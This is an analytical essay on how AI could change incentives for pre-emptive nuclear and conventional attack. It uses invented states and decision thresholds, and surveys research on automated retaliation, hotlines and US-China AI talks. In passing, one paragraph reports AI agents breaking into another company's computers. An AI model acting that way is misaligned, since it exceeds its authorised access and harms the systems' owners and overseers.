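Suppose Corvia and Tarn both have nuclear weapons, and each could absorb the other's attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. This *second-strike capability* should remove the reward for attacking first. If Corvia fires, Tarn's surviving missiles will destroy it, and Corvia can still retaliate if it waits and Tarn fires first. Corvia's president therefore has nothing to gain by hurrying, even when a satellite has gone dead at two in the morning.

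The strike-or-wait formula shows what happens as the weapons become easier to destroy. Peace is still worth 85 points to Corvia, but the other outcomes score far below zero because the war would be nuclear. As before, the numbers are invented.

| How much a surprise attack can destroy | Corvia strikes first (F) | Both strike at once (B) | Tarn strikes first (S) | Chance of attack above which Corvia should strike |
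|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little to matter | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | None |
| Most of the other side's weapons | −400 | −700 | −1,000 | 0.62 |
| Nearly all of them | −100 | −550 | −1,000 | 0.29 |

When both sides' nuclear forces are secure, firing first does Corvia no good, even if its president is certain that Tarn is about to attack. When a surprise attack could destroy nearly all of the other side's forces, she should fire once she puts the chance of attack above 0.29. That is less than half her threshold in the conventional crisis, although a nuclear war would be far worse. The threshold is lower because a first strike would spare Corvia most of the catastrophe.

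On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed how a second-strike capability might fail. An attacker could find and destroy the weapons, or disable the command and warning systems that retaliation depends on. Missile defences might also stop the few missiles that survived. Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that AI will let any country do these things reliably.

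### Finding every launcher

A missile on a truck survives by moving. Winter-Levy thinks that software trained on images of these trucks could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search and bombard. How much it shrinks depends on the time between the last picture and the explosion. Say Tarn's trucks drive at 40 kilometres an hour, Corvia takes 30 minutes to analyse a picture, and its missile takes another 20 to arrive. By then, a truck could be anywhere in a circle of about 3,500 square kilometres. Software that cuts the analysis to 5 minutes reduces the circle to about 870 square kilometres.

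Tarn could undo that improvement by buying trucks that go twice as fast. Corvia's software also doesn't shorten the missile's flight time. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon until 2024, makes a similar point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He argues that an attacker that knows where a launcher is at one moment must still pass on the information and fire, and by then the launcher may have gone.

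Lalwani lists other cheap ways to hide, such as netting over roads, decoys, and driving at night or under cloud. In a crisis, a country could also attack the satellites overhead to open gaps in their coverage. This would protect its launchers, but a rival might well see the attack as the start of a war.

A disarming attack also has to succeed against almost every weapon at once. If Tarn has 100 launchers and Corvia has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, an average of five would survive, and the chance of destroying them all is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying them all is about 37 per cent. These figures hold only if the chances are independent, which they may not be, because one flaw in Corvia's software could save many launchers and one breakthrough could expose them all.

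Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are vast and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI might combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. But one missile submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing a single boat could ruin the attack. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the US Navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. Even then, the Navy could not have disarmed the Soviet Union.

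### Could a large lead in AI make it possible?

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that cost rather than physics has prevented a disarming attack. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Its rival would still pay the old prices for each new silo or submarine.

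The argument depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to neutralize it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender spends more than the attacker. He then imagines interceptors at $100,000, which would require a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he forecasts would only make the two costs equal, and the defender would also have to pay for interceptors that miss or are used on cheap decoys.

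Even a tenfold reduction looks ambitious on the figures Pimpale gives for two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for nothing, 31 to 51 per cent of the cost would remain, which is only a two- or threefold reduction. Pimpale argues that parts could become cheaper too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, but its materials may cost only a few thousand. Military products also carry more paperwork than commercial ones, so AI might save more on them, but a tenfold reduction would still require it to remove most of the cost of production.

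His stronger point is that a government that expects to lose its deterrent may act before any of this equipment exists. It may build more weapons, plan to launch on warning, or attack its rival's satellites and chip supply, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect the threatened state to adapt in time, unless AI advances unusually fast. They also doubt that a president would trust an untested system enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons. The podcast's written summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), adds that a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would leave enough to do vast damage. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) puts China's arsenal at roughly 600 warheads, on course for about 1,500 by 2035, so the surviving five per cent would be about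 30 warheads now and 75 then.

They also point to political restraint. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did, but did not attack. Its leaders thought the public would not accept such a war and did not want to look like the aggressor. This fits Reiter's explanation of why pre-emptive wars are rare.

These arguments are most convincing for a leader choosing between war and peace, and do less to restrain one who believes missiles are about to arrive. In the table's second case, starting a war would leave Corvia 485 points worse off than peace, yet its president should still fire if she thinks an attack is clearly more likely than not.

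### Silencing the command system

An attacker that cannot find the weapons might try to stop the order to use them. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including infrared satellites, radars, command aircraft and radio stations. Some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground that might survive even a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that better targeting software would do little against such bunkers, and that cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to help. Even delaying the order might give the attacker time to hit more launchers.

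Hackers would probably need lasting access to the network, which the defender might discover. They could not rehearse on the real target without seeming to start a nuclear war, and a replica built for practice would be only as accurate as their knowledge of the secret network. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate. The commander opens it if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country.

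These doubts do not always stop people in simulations. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that in one scenario of the war games Schneider ran with two colleagues, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with an exploit against the enemy's nuclear command network launched a nuclear attack. That share is large for a decision to use nuclear weapons.

### One satellite, two missions

A state can threaten its rival's nuclear forces without meaning to. *Entanglement* is the use of the same sensors, satellites or networks for both conventional and nuclear missions, and the physicist James Acton has done much to explain its dangers. In a war over the strait it might work like this:

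1. Tarn has a satellite that detects the heat of missile launches. It gives warning of a nuclear attack, and it also tells Tarn's air defences when conventional missiles are coming.
2. Corvia wants its conventional missiles to get through, so it jams the satellite.
3. Tarn loses part of its nuclear warning along with its warning of conventional missiles.
4. Tarn's officers cannot tell which loss Corvia intended, because the jamming looks the same in either case.
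5. Tarn moves its nuclear launchers out of their bases for safety. Corvia sees them leave and wonders whether Tarn is about to use them.

Tarn's officers might avoid the fourth step by reasoning through the probabilities. Suppose they put the chance of an imminent nuclear attack at 2 per cent. If Corvia would jam the satellite in any war at all, the jamming is not evidence of a coming nuclear attack, and the estimate should stay at 2 per cent. If Corvia would jam it in only half of conventional wars, but always before a nuclear attack, the estimate rises to about 4 per cent. Tarn is harmed more by losing a sensor that could have shown whether missiles followed. It has less time to decide, and its staff may not do the arithmetic so calmly.

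In 2018 the US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on warning and command systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons. A partial test of this risk came in May 2024, when Ukrainian drones struck a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to see the strike as preparation for a Ukrainian nuclear attack. Russia would have had more to fear if American missiles had hit the same radar.

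### Surveillance that invites action

Better surveillance can help leaders understand a crisis, but it can also tempt them to act. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study by Hersman, Younis and colleagues for the think tank CSIS, examines 28 surveillance and related technologies for features that might encourage escalation. It calls a system *vulnerable* if an opponent can stop it from working, and *dual-use* if it serves both conventional and nuclear missions. A *pre-emptive* system lets its user disrupt an opponent's plans before they are complete, and an *action-enabling* one creates new military options.

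One system can have several of these features at once. An underwater drone sent to watch Tarn's ordinary submarines may find them in the same port as its nuclear missile submarines, and Tarn cannot know which ones interest Corvia. A high-altitude drone over Tarn's territory may collect information that makes an attack look promising, but it is easy to shoot down. If Tarn shoots it down, Corvia must either accept the loss or escalate. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement, so they identify plausible dangers but do not show how often these would lead to war.

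The temptation to strike first is strongest when a sensor detects missiles being readied. American planners call attempts to stop a missile before it takes off *left of launch*, because they come before the launch on a timeline that runs left to right. The methods include hacking, jamming, sabotage and bombing. In one example from Hersman and colleagues, a drone detects nuclear missiles leaving their base, and the state that sent the drone destroys either the missiles or the road.

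The Pentagon's 2019 Missile Defense Review included plans to attack missiles before launch in regional wars and in wars with what it called rogue states. It relied on deterrence to prevent large Russian or Chinese nuclear attacks. President Trump's January 2025 order for a national missile shield also called for ways to defeat missiles before launch, and its overall aim was to defend against great powers as well as weaker states.

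Such a plan looks defensive to Corvia because it concerns missiles that may be about to kill people, but Tarn might see a plan to disarm it. If Tarn moves its missiles to safety, it could now provoke an attack on them as well as alarm Corvia, so it has a reason to move them early in a crisis or to fire them before Corvia can act.

### Which states will take risks with AI?

Horowitz thinks there is too little evidence to say whether AI will make nuclear war more or less likely. He expects its effect to depend on how confident each nuclear state is that it could retaliate. A confident state has little reason to trust unproven software with early warning or launch decisions. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the opening minutes may accept the risk of software mistakes because it considers that the lesser danger.

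By this reasoning the United States should be cautious, while North Korea and perhaps Pakistan should be more tempted. Russia has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weak. He adds that authoritarian leaders may prefer machines because they do not trust their soldiers to obey.

He also expects the risk to change as people learn what the software can do. Early enthusiasm leads them to trust it too much. In 2003, the crews of American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft partly because they were falsely confident that the system had identified its targets correctly. After a few accidents, people may trust the software too little and ignore a tool that could have exposed a false alarm. The risk is greatest when governments are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system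 that is still unreliable. If the software becomes reliable, it could detect a launch sooner and give leaders more time to think.

Horowitz's main reason for optimism is that armed forces want weapons that work and that they control. They test new systems heavily and have strong reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. This argument is persuasive for a state that feels safe, but less so for a government that expects a disarming attack, because that government may see caution as the greater risk.

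If he is right, one country's progress can make another country's AI more dangerous. Suppose Corvia builds software that finds Tarn's launchers more quickly. Tarn loses confidence in its second strike and automates part of its response. Corvia then faces a higher risk of accidental launch from the weapons it had hoped to neutralize. Corvia cannot avoid this risk by keeping the software secret, because Tarn may assume the worst about what it cannot see.

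The argument is difficult to test because governments do not publish how confident they are that they could retaliate. The Soviet case suggests that warhead counts would be a poor measure of this confidence. Soviet leaders had thousands of warheads but still worried that an attack might leave nobody able to order their use.

### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

The Soviet answer was Perimeter (also known as Dead Hand), a system that automated part of what earlier governments had done through pre-delegation. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was none, it gave launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, on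 the assumption that the leaders were dead.

Some form of Perimeter may still be active, though accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. If the usual description is right, a person made the last decision, but he would have been cut off from his government and dependent on a machine for information about what had happened. States have no agreed definition of human control over nuclear weapons, as *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, by the Arms Control Association, notes, and Perimeter would meet a loose one.

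Like pre-delegation, such a system reduces what an enemy gains by killing the leaders. It could also make a crisis safer, because leaders who know that retaliation will follow their deaths can wait when a warning looks doubtful. But the system deters only an enemy that knows about it, and Moscow did not announce Perimeter during the Cold War. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued since 2019 that the United States needs its own dead hand, because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave too little time for a human response.

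Opponents usually cite the false alarm of 26 September 1983, when Soviet early-warning equipment reported an American nuclear attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack to his superiors. Perimeter would probably not have responded to that alarm, because no bomb had exploded on Soviet soil and Moscow could still communicate. A machine that fired on warning alone might have started a nuclear war. The choice of trigger therefore matters at least as much as the degree of automation.

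Biased data can also distort a system's results even when its sensors work perfectly. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selected information that tended to confirm their belief in American hostility. Its biased results contributed to a scare later in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

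### Threats that a computer would carry out

A state could also use automation to coerce an opponent. Threatening a nuclear-armed opponent is hard because carrying out the threat would be suicidal, and the opponent knows it. A computer would not hold back for that reason unless someone had programmed it to. A leader might make the threat more believable by handing the decision to a computer, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

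In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on British citizens and members of Parliament. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin would make the final decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian early warning detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed that Putin gave the order.

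In the first study, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one of the two versions, assigned at random. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher on average. Of this group, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent of each group supported using force.

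The text for the automated threat included a sentence stressing that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision, which may have exaggerated the effect. A second study, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, left that sentence out. A third, in October 2024, showed 117 members of Parliament both versions in random order. All three studies at least partly supported the idea that automation makes nuclear threats more believable or more effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

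The intelligence agencies' confirmation also makes the automated threat look stronger than it might in reality, where it might persuade fewer people. Software is hard to inspect from outside, so a British prime minister would have to wonder whether Putin had really switched the system on or had kept a way to stop it. The confirmation is still a sensible design choice, because the researchers wanted to compare two strong threats.

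Respondents were asked whether they supported or opposed the use of force in Estonia, but not whether they would first try to disable the launch system, which a government would probably consider. If a machine will fire as soon as NATO aircraft appear, NATO has a reason to blind its sensors or attack its computers before sending them. An automated threat might frighten an opponent into backing down, or it might give the opponent a new incentive to act first.

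According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the public thought accidental nuclear use was more likely when the threat was automated, but the members of Parliament, who might have to respond to such a system, did not. France, China, the United Kingdom and the United States have each made some commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not.

### How rare would mistakes have to be?

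Automated retaliation is worth having only if it prevents more nuclear attacks than it causes. Suppose Tarn faces a month-long crisis in which the chance of a Corvian nuclear attack is 1 per cent, and an automated system would halve it. If the system has a one in 10,000 chance of launching by mistake each day, it adds a risk of about 0.3 per cent over the month, so Tarn's total risk falls from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. If Tarn then forgets to switch the system off, the risk of a mistaken launch over a whole year is about 3.6 per cent, far higher than the risk the system was meant to reduce.

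Nobody knows the real error rate, and testing could hardly establish it. Tarn's engineers would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a mistaken launch to be 95 per cent confident that the daily chance of one was below one in 10,000. They could simulate attacks much faster, but they have no real nuclear war to check the simulations against. Tarn would want the system switched on in a crisis, when jammers are running, satellites are failing and launchers are leaving their bases on both sides, and quiet days would be poor evidence of how it would perform then.

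## What would lower the reward for acting first?

A government can lower the reward for striking first by limiting what an opening attack destroys, learning to keep fighting afterwards, giving its rival less reason to expect an attack, or giving its own leaders longer to decide. Automated retaliation is also meant to make a first strike pointless, by guaranteeing a reply, but it is less safe because a fault in it could start the war.

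Suppose Corvia and Tarn both protected their networks so well that the speed premium of 20 points vanished. Corvia's score for striking first would fall from 60 to 50, and its score for being struck first would rise from 30 to 40. The president's threshold for striking would rise from 0.625 to 35/(35 + 5), or 0.875. Striking first would still score 10 points more than being struck first, and spare computers would not remove that gap because it has nothing to do with networks.

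Corvia can get part of the benefit alone. If only Corvia protects its network, its score for being struck first rises from 30 to 40 and its threshold rises to 25/(25 + 5), or 0.83. Tarn then gains less by attacking. If its scores were originally the same as Corvia's, its score for striking first falls from 60 to 50 and its threshold rises to 35/(35 + 15), or 0.70. Both presidents become more patient, although only Corvia pays for the protection.

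### More sites and more routes

The simplest protection is to have more than one of everything. Say Tarn's missiles have an 80 per cent chance of destroying any one computing site. If all of Corvia's targeting runs in one building, Tarn has an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. If any of four sites can take over the work, Tarn must destroy all four, and its chance drops to 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. With ten sites it is 11 per cent. These figures assume the sites fail independently, but hackers who find a flaw in software that all ten share could disable them together.

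The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that, according to analysts, both the United States and Iran had attacked data centres around the Persian Gulf. Companies now sell portable data centres, and the US Navy has put one, Armada's Galleon, aboard a warship. Armada's chief executive, Dan Wright, wants the armed forces to "stockpile AI in a box" around the world. If an attack is coming, the Galleon can send its data to another unit and erase its own copy. That would keep secrets from the enemy, but the transfer needs a working link just when an enemy is most likely to be jamming it. Most of these claims come from people with a commercial interest.

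Computing close to the sensor also shortens the distance data must travel. Tyler Sweatt, who now runs a software company, told The Washington Times that his unit set out sensors disguised as rocks at an outpost in Afghanistan in 2006. A gunfight broke out about two days later. A day and a half after that, someone telephoned to warn him that people were approaching. The sensors had worked, but their data had gone to the United States and back, so the warning came late even though nobody was trying to interrupt the data.

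Dispersed sites still have to exchange data, so they need spare links that fail for different reasons. One attack can cut two cables in the same trench, but an attacker would need three different methods to disable a cable, a satellite and a high-frequency radio. The radio carries far less data than the cable, so staff have to decide beforehand which messages go first. A ceasefire would be easier to arrange if orders to stop firing were sent before pictures.

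All this requires money and trained people, and every extra site gives hackers another way in. It can also frighten a rival. If Corvia waits for a crisis before moving its computers into the countryside, it will look to Tarn like a country getting ready to fight.

### The US Army's move to Europe

The US Army did something very like this before the 2026 Iran war. *Before Iran war, Army NETCOM transferred network and C2 services between theaters* (Lawrence, 2026) describes how it worked, based on remarks by Major General Jacqueline McPhail. She heads the Network Enterprise Technology Command (NETCOM), which runs the Army's networks.

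McPhail said that attacks on network infrastructure in the twelve-day war of June 2025 had made NETCOM work out which sites the Army's Middle East headquarters could not do without. These included a data centre that supplied most of the headquarters' network and security services, and a hub for satellite communications. NETCOM and the headquarters then held exercises to decide where in Europe or elsewhere to move the satellite work if Iran knocked those sites out.

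Before the attack of 28 February, NETCOM gave Europe the ability to take over the Middle East's network. The transfer covered cloud services, shares of bandwidth and the authority to change network settings. Setup was slow because the Army had built each region's network to a different design, so engineers had to reproduce the Middle Eastern one in Europe. Staff from the Middle East's cyber centre moved there to run it. McPhail called the operation a "digital passage of lines", after the manoeuvre in which one unit moves through another's position, and said nobody had done it before. Her main worry was taking capacity from Europe while she prepared the Middle East for war.

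The precaution was sensible. Iran struck two satellite terminals at the US naval base in Bahrain early in the war. But a NETCOM spokesman declined to tell Lawrence whether the Army ever used the backup. The transfer therefore shows that an army can prepare for the loss of a regional hub, but not how well it would cope with that loss.

It also shows why resilience can look like preparation for war, since in this case the same steps served both purposes. McPhail wanted the region to have its network so that it could "go to major combat operations", and the United States then attacked. If Iranian intelligence had noticed network staff leaving for Europe, it would have been right to expect a war. A government that wants to reassure its rival should build its backups in quiet years and leave them running, so that nothing changes when a crisis begins.

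Since 2021 the Army has, for other reasons, been merging nearly 70 separate networks into one, which should make the next transfer quicker. But an intruder may be able to go further in a single shared network than in a regional one. Europe was also a fairly safe place to put a backup in a war with Iran, but McPhail is applying the lessons to the Pacific, where China has many more ways to reach the alternative sites.

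### Fighting on without the network

A thorough enough attacker can eventually disable every backup, so a force also needs a way to fight without them, such as paper maps, target lists printed daily, voice radio and weapons that crews can aim by hand. In Schneider's terms, this keeps a force digitally enabled instead of dependent.

Practising without the network takes time from other training. Suppose this lowers the hit rate of the crew with the upgraded radar from 85 per cent to 83 per cent when the network is working, but lets the crew hit 50 per cent of its targets when the network is down, instead of none. The practice then raises the crew's average hit rate if the network is down more than about 4 per cent of the time. An enemy also gains less by attacking the network, because the hit rate falls by 33 percentage points instead of 85. The crew benefits from this weaker incentive even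 if the attack never comes.

Armies may still neglect it, because they would see the two lost points in every exercise but the benefit only in a war. Hegseth's review of exercises without AI makes this more likely. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June 2026 could make it less likely, since one of their aims is to protect human skills as the armed forces adopt AI, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. Congress had passed neither bill by late November.

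A worse drawback of a paper target list is that a force relying on it will shoot at fixed targets, as Iran did. More civilians live and work around ports, airfields and power stations than around missile trucks. Tarn's reply would be easier for Corvia to predict, but not necessarily less harmful.

Putting the computing on the drone avoids this, since the drone can then keep looking for launchers after its link fails. But each step that makes the drone harder to jam also makes it harder to control, so this remedy conflicts with the agreements on human control that diplomats are trying to reach.

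### Who may fire when the link is down?

AI can support either central or local command. Good software lets a headquarters direct far more batteries than before, which tempts leaders to keep every decision there and makes the headquarters a better target. A small model on a battery's own computer can give the local commander some of the analysis that only headquarters used to have, though that analysis is based only on what the battery's sensors detect.

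The danger of letting local commanders fire on their own grows with their number. Suppose Tarn has 50 battery commanders, each with a 1 per cent chance of mistaking an ordinary fault for the start of a war. If all 50 lose contact and may fire at Corvia, the chance that at least one fires by mistake is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. If the decision stays with one equally careful person in the capital, the chance is 1 per cent.

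Tarn could delegate less than this by letting commanders who lose contact move, hide and shoot down incoming missiles, but requiring an order to fire at Corvia. The batteries would then be more likely to survive, and no single officer could start the war. But Corvia could still expect some hours without return fire, so part of the reward for striking first would remain. Tarn could reduce that reward further by allowing commanders to fire back once they have lost contact and enemy missiles have landed, which is roughly how American presidents limited nuclear pre-delegation. But those commanders would be harder to stop when the war ended.

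Horowitz warns that governments may choose the riskier kinds of delegation out of fear. If they think AI has made conventional war so fast that they could lose before they had time to decide anything, they may give subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons, or plan to launch on warning.

### What a telephone call can settle

Better networks change how much each side would lose in a war. Hotlines are meant to change q, the chance of attack that each president has in mind. When Corvia's satellite went silent, the chance that Tarn was attacking rose to 0.70 if such failures were rare in peacetime. Suppose Tarn's president then calls to say he had nothing to do with it. He would say this whether Tarn was peaceful or about to launch its missiles, so the call by itself should hardly change the Corvian president's estimate.

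It becomes useful if he offers something that an attacker would not. He might pull his jamming ships back where Corvia's radar can see them. If a peaceful Tarn would do this eight times in ten and an attacker only once in ten, the chance of attack falls to

(0.70 × 0.1) / (0.70 × 0.1 + 0.30 × 0.8) = 0.23,

well below her threshold of 0.625. The line is valuable because it lets the two presidents arrange such a gesture within minutes.

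A hotline helps only if someone answers it, and an unanswered call can make matters worse. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. A hotline is also no help if the attack has cut it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, has a project, CATALINK, to build a communications system resilient enough for leaders to use in a conflict. *Before the first AI crisis*, by three of its staff (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis forces them to use the hotline.

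### The American and Chinese channel

The two governments agreed to set up a channel of this kind when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports the White House version of the agreement, a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. China's version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), is much the same, except that the Americans now call AI "super intelligence".

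Two months later the channel was still mostly a plan. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, it is meant to let each government alert the other quickly if one of its AI models is involved in a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. In early December, it was unclear from public reporting whether that round had taken place.

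In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described what the channel still lacks. Each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff. He thought a likely trigger for a notification would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, much as OpenAI's agents broke into those of the American company Hugging Face in July.

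That problem differs from the one in the strait. A stray AI agent inside a Chinese power company could look like the start of an attack, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche as saying it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not. But a jammed satellite or a collision between patrol boats may involve no AI model, and would then fall outside the channel as Bessent described it.

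Older military talks between China and the US come closer to lowering the reward for acting first. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the two defence ministries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that naval officers met in Shanghai later that month to review the rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea. A memorandum on preventing accidents remains unfinished. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views within the US administration.

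### Promises about machines, satellites and accidents

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. China's account calls for human control of AI but names no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

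If approving the operation is enough to keep the promise, a general could release 500 drones and let them choose their own targets for a week. If someone must approve every strike, both armies would have to give up the jam-proof drones they want. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to depend on the machine's recommendation unless the two sides define which decisions people must make.

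Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Human control would stop a faulty program from launching an attack by itself, but it does little to prevent deliberate pre-emption. Corvia's president is human, and her generals are urging her to fire. Neither side can easily check the other's software, so a government that suspects its rival of cheating may cheat as well.

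A promise to leave nuclear command systems and warning satellites alone would address entanglement directly. The United States and the Soviet Union once made modest promises of this kind. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The following year they promised not to interfere with the satellites and other equipment each used to verify their arms-control agreements.

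Malicious software in a command network may go unnoticed, unlike a jammed satellite, and a victim who finds it often cannot tell whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare an attack. Inspectors looking for it would need access to a country's most secret computers. Satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional missions are also a problem, because a state could put its conventional targeting equipment on a protected satellite to deter its enemy from attacking it.

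A promise that both sides normally keep would also make any interference more alarming. In the earlier example, Corvia would jam Tarn's warning satellite in half of all conventional wars, so jamming raised Tarn's estimate of an imminent nuclear attack only from 2 per cent to 4. If a promise led Corvia to jam the satellite in only a tenth of them, the same jamming would raise the estimate to 17 per cent. Tarn would have fewer scares, but each would be more serious. The promise is probably still worth having, provided both sides can recognize an ordinary fault.

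Confidence-building measures, which make military activity easier for a rival to interpret, might help lower the reward for acting first. Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, under which states would share information about how they deploy systems that use machine learning. It would be modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the American and Soviet navies reached in 1972. He also counts the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which sixty countries have endorsed, as a start on common rules.

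If both sides used such a forum to exchange records of ordinary outages every year, Corvia's president would have something better than her engineers' guess about how often satellites fail when nobody is attacking. The records would also show Tarn which parts of Corvia's network break most easily, so Corvia might prefer to withhold some of them. And once both sides accept that drones and satellites have accidents, an attacker can describe its opening move as an accident.

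### When does waiting help?

A rule against acting quickly gives leaders more time. Suppose a rule forbids Corvia from striking for two hours after its satellite fails, by which time any attack would have arrived. In the earlier example of 1,000 nights, with a satellite that rarely fails by itself, 45 outages came with an attack and 19 did not.

The rule avoids 19 needless wars. Corvia would have lost 25 points in each, so it keeps 475 points. But it must also absorb 45 attacks that it would otherwise have met with a simultaneous strike, losing 15 points each time, or 675 in total. On these numbers, the rule leaves Corvia 200 points worse off.

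Two changes would reverse the result. First, Corvia could make its network resilient enough before adopting the rule that it would lose only 5 points more when struck first than in a simultaneous exchange. It would then lose 225 points from the 45 attacks, and the rule would be well worth having. Second, Tarn could adopt a two-hour rule too, which would prevent those of the 45 attacks that come from Tarn misreading a fault of its own. Corvia benefits if 31 or fewer attacks remain. If Tarn makes no such rule, or ignores it, Corvia's rule only gives Tarn two hours to attack without being struck first.

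Neither side can see the other's rule, but each can see physical delays, such as missiles stored in a depot two hours' drive from their launchers. A satellite photograph of Corvia's full depot would reassure Tarn far more than a promise. But if Corvia sends trucks to the depot, Tarn will rush trucks to its own, and the two will race to load their missiles. A crisis that begins this way could be more dangerous than one in which both sides had been armed all along.

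### The case for being faster

Many people in American defence would reject most of this section because they think the way to prevent an attack is to be quicker than the attacker. Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) argue enthusiastically for this view in *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* The article discloses that Tadross and Strohmeyer work for Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon.

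Jensen and colleagues imagine military staffs in which AI agents for intelligence, planning and logistics work together overnight, test plans against one another and give people the best options in the morning. The agents would notice small signs of hostile intent that a human analyst would miss. In a crisis they would produce responses in seconds, while Western staffs now take 24 to 72 hours. A force like this would see what an enemy was planning and "move first, taking steps to deter or disrupt them". Enemies would doubt that their plans were secret or would work, and so would not attack. Jensen and colleagues expect the advantage to be "overwhelmingly decisive at every level of warfare", and fear that authoritarian states will gain it if democracies do not.

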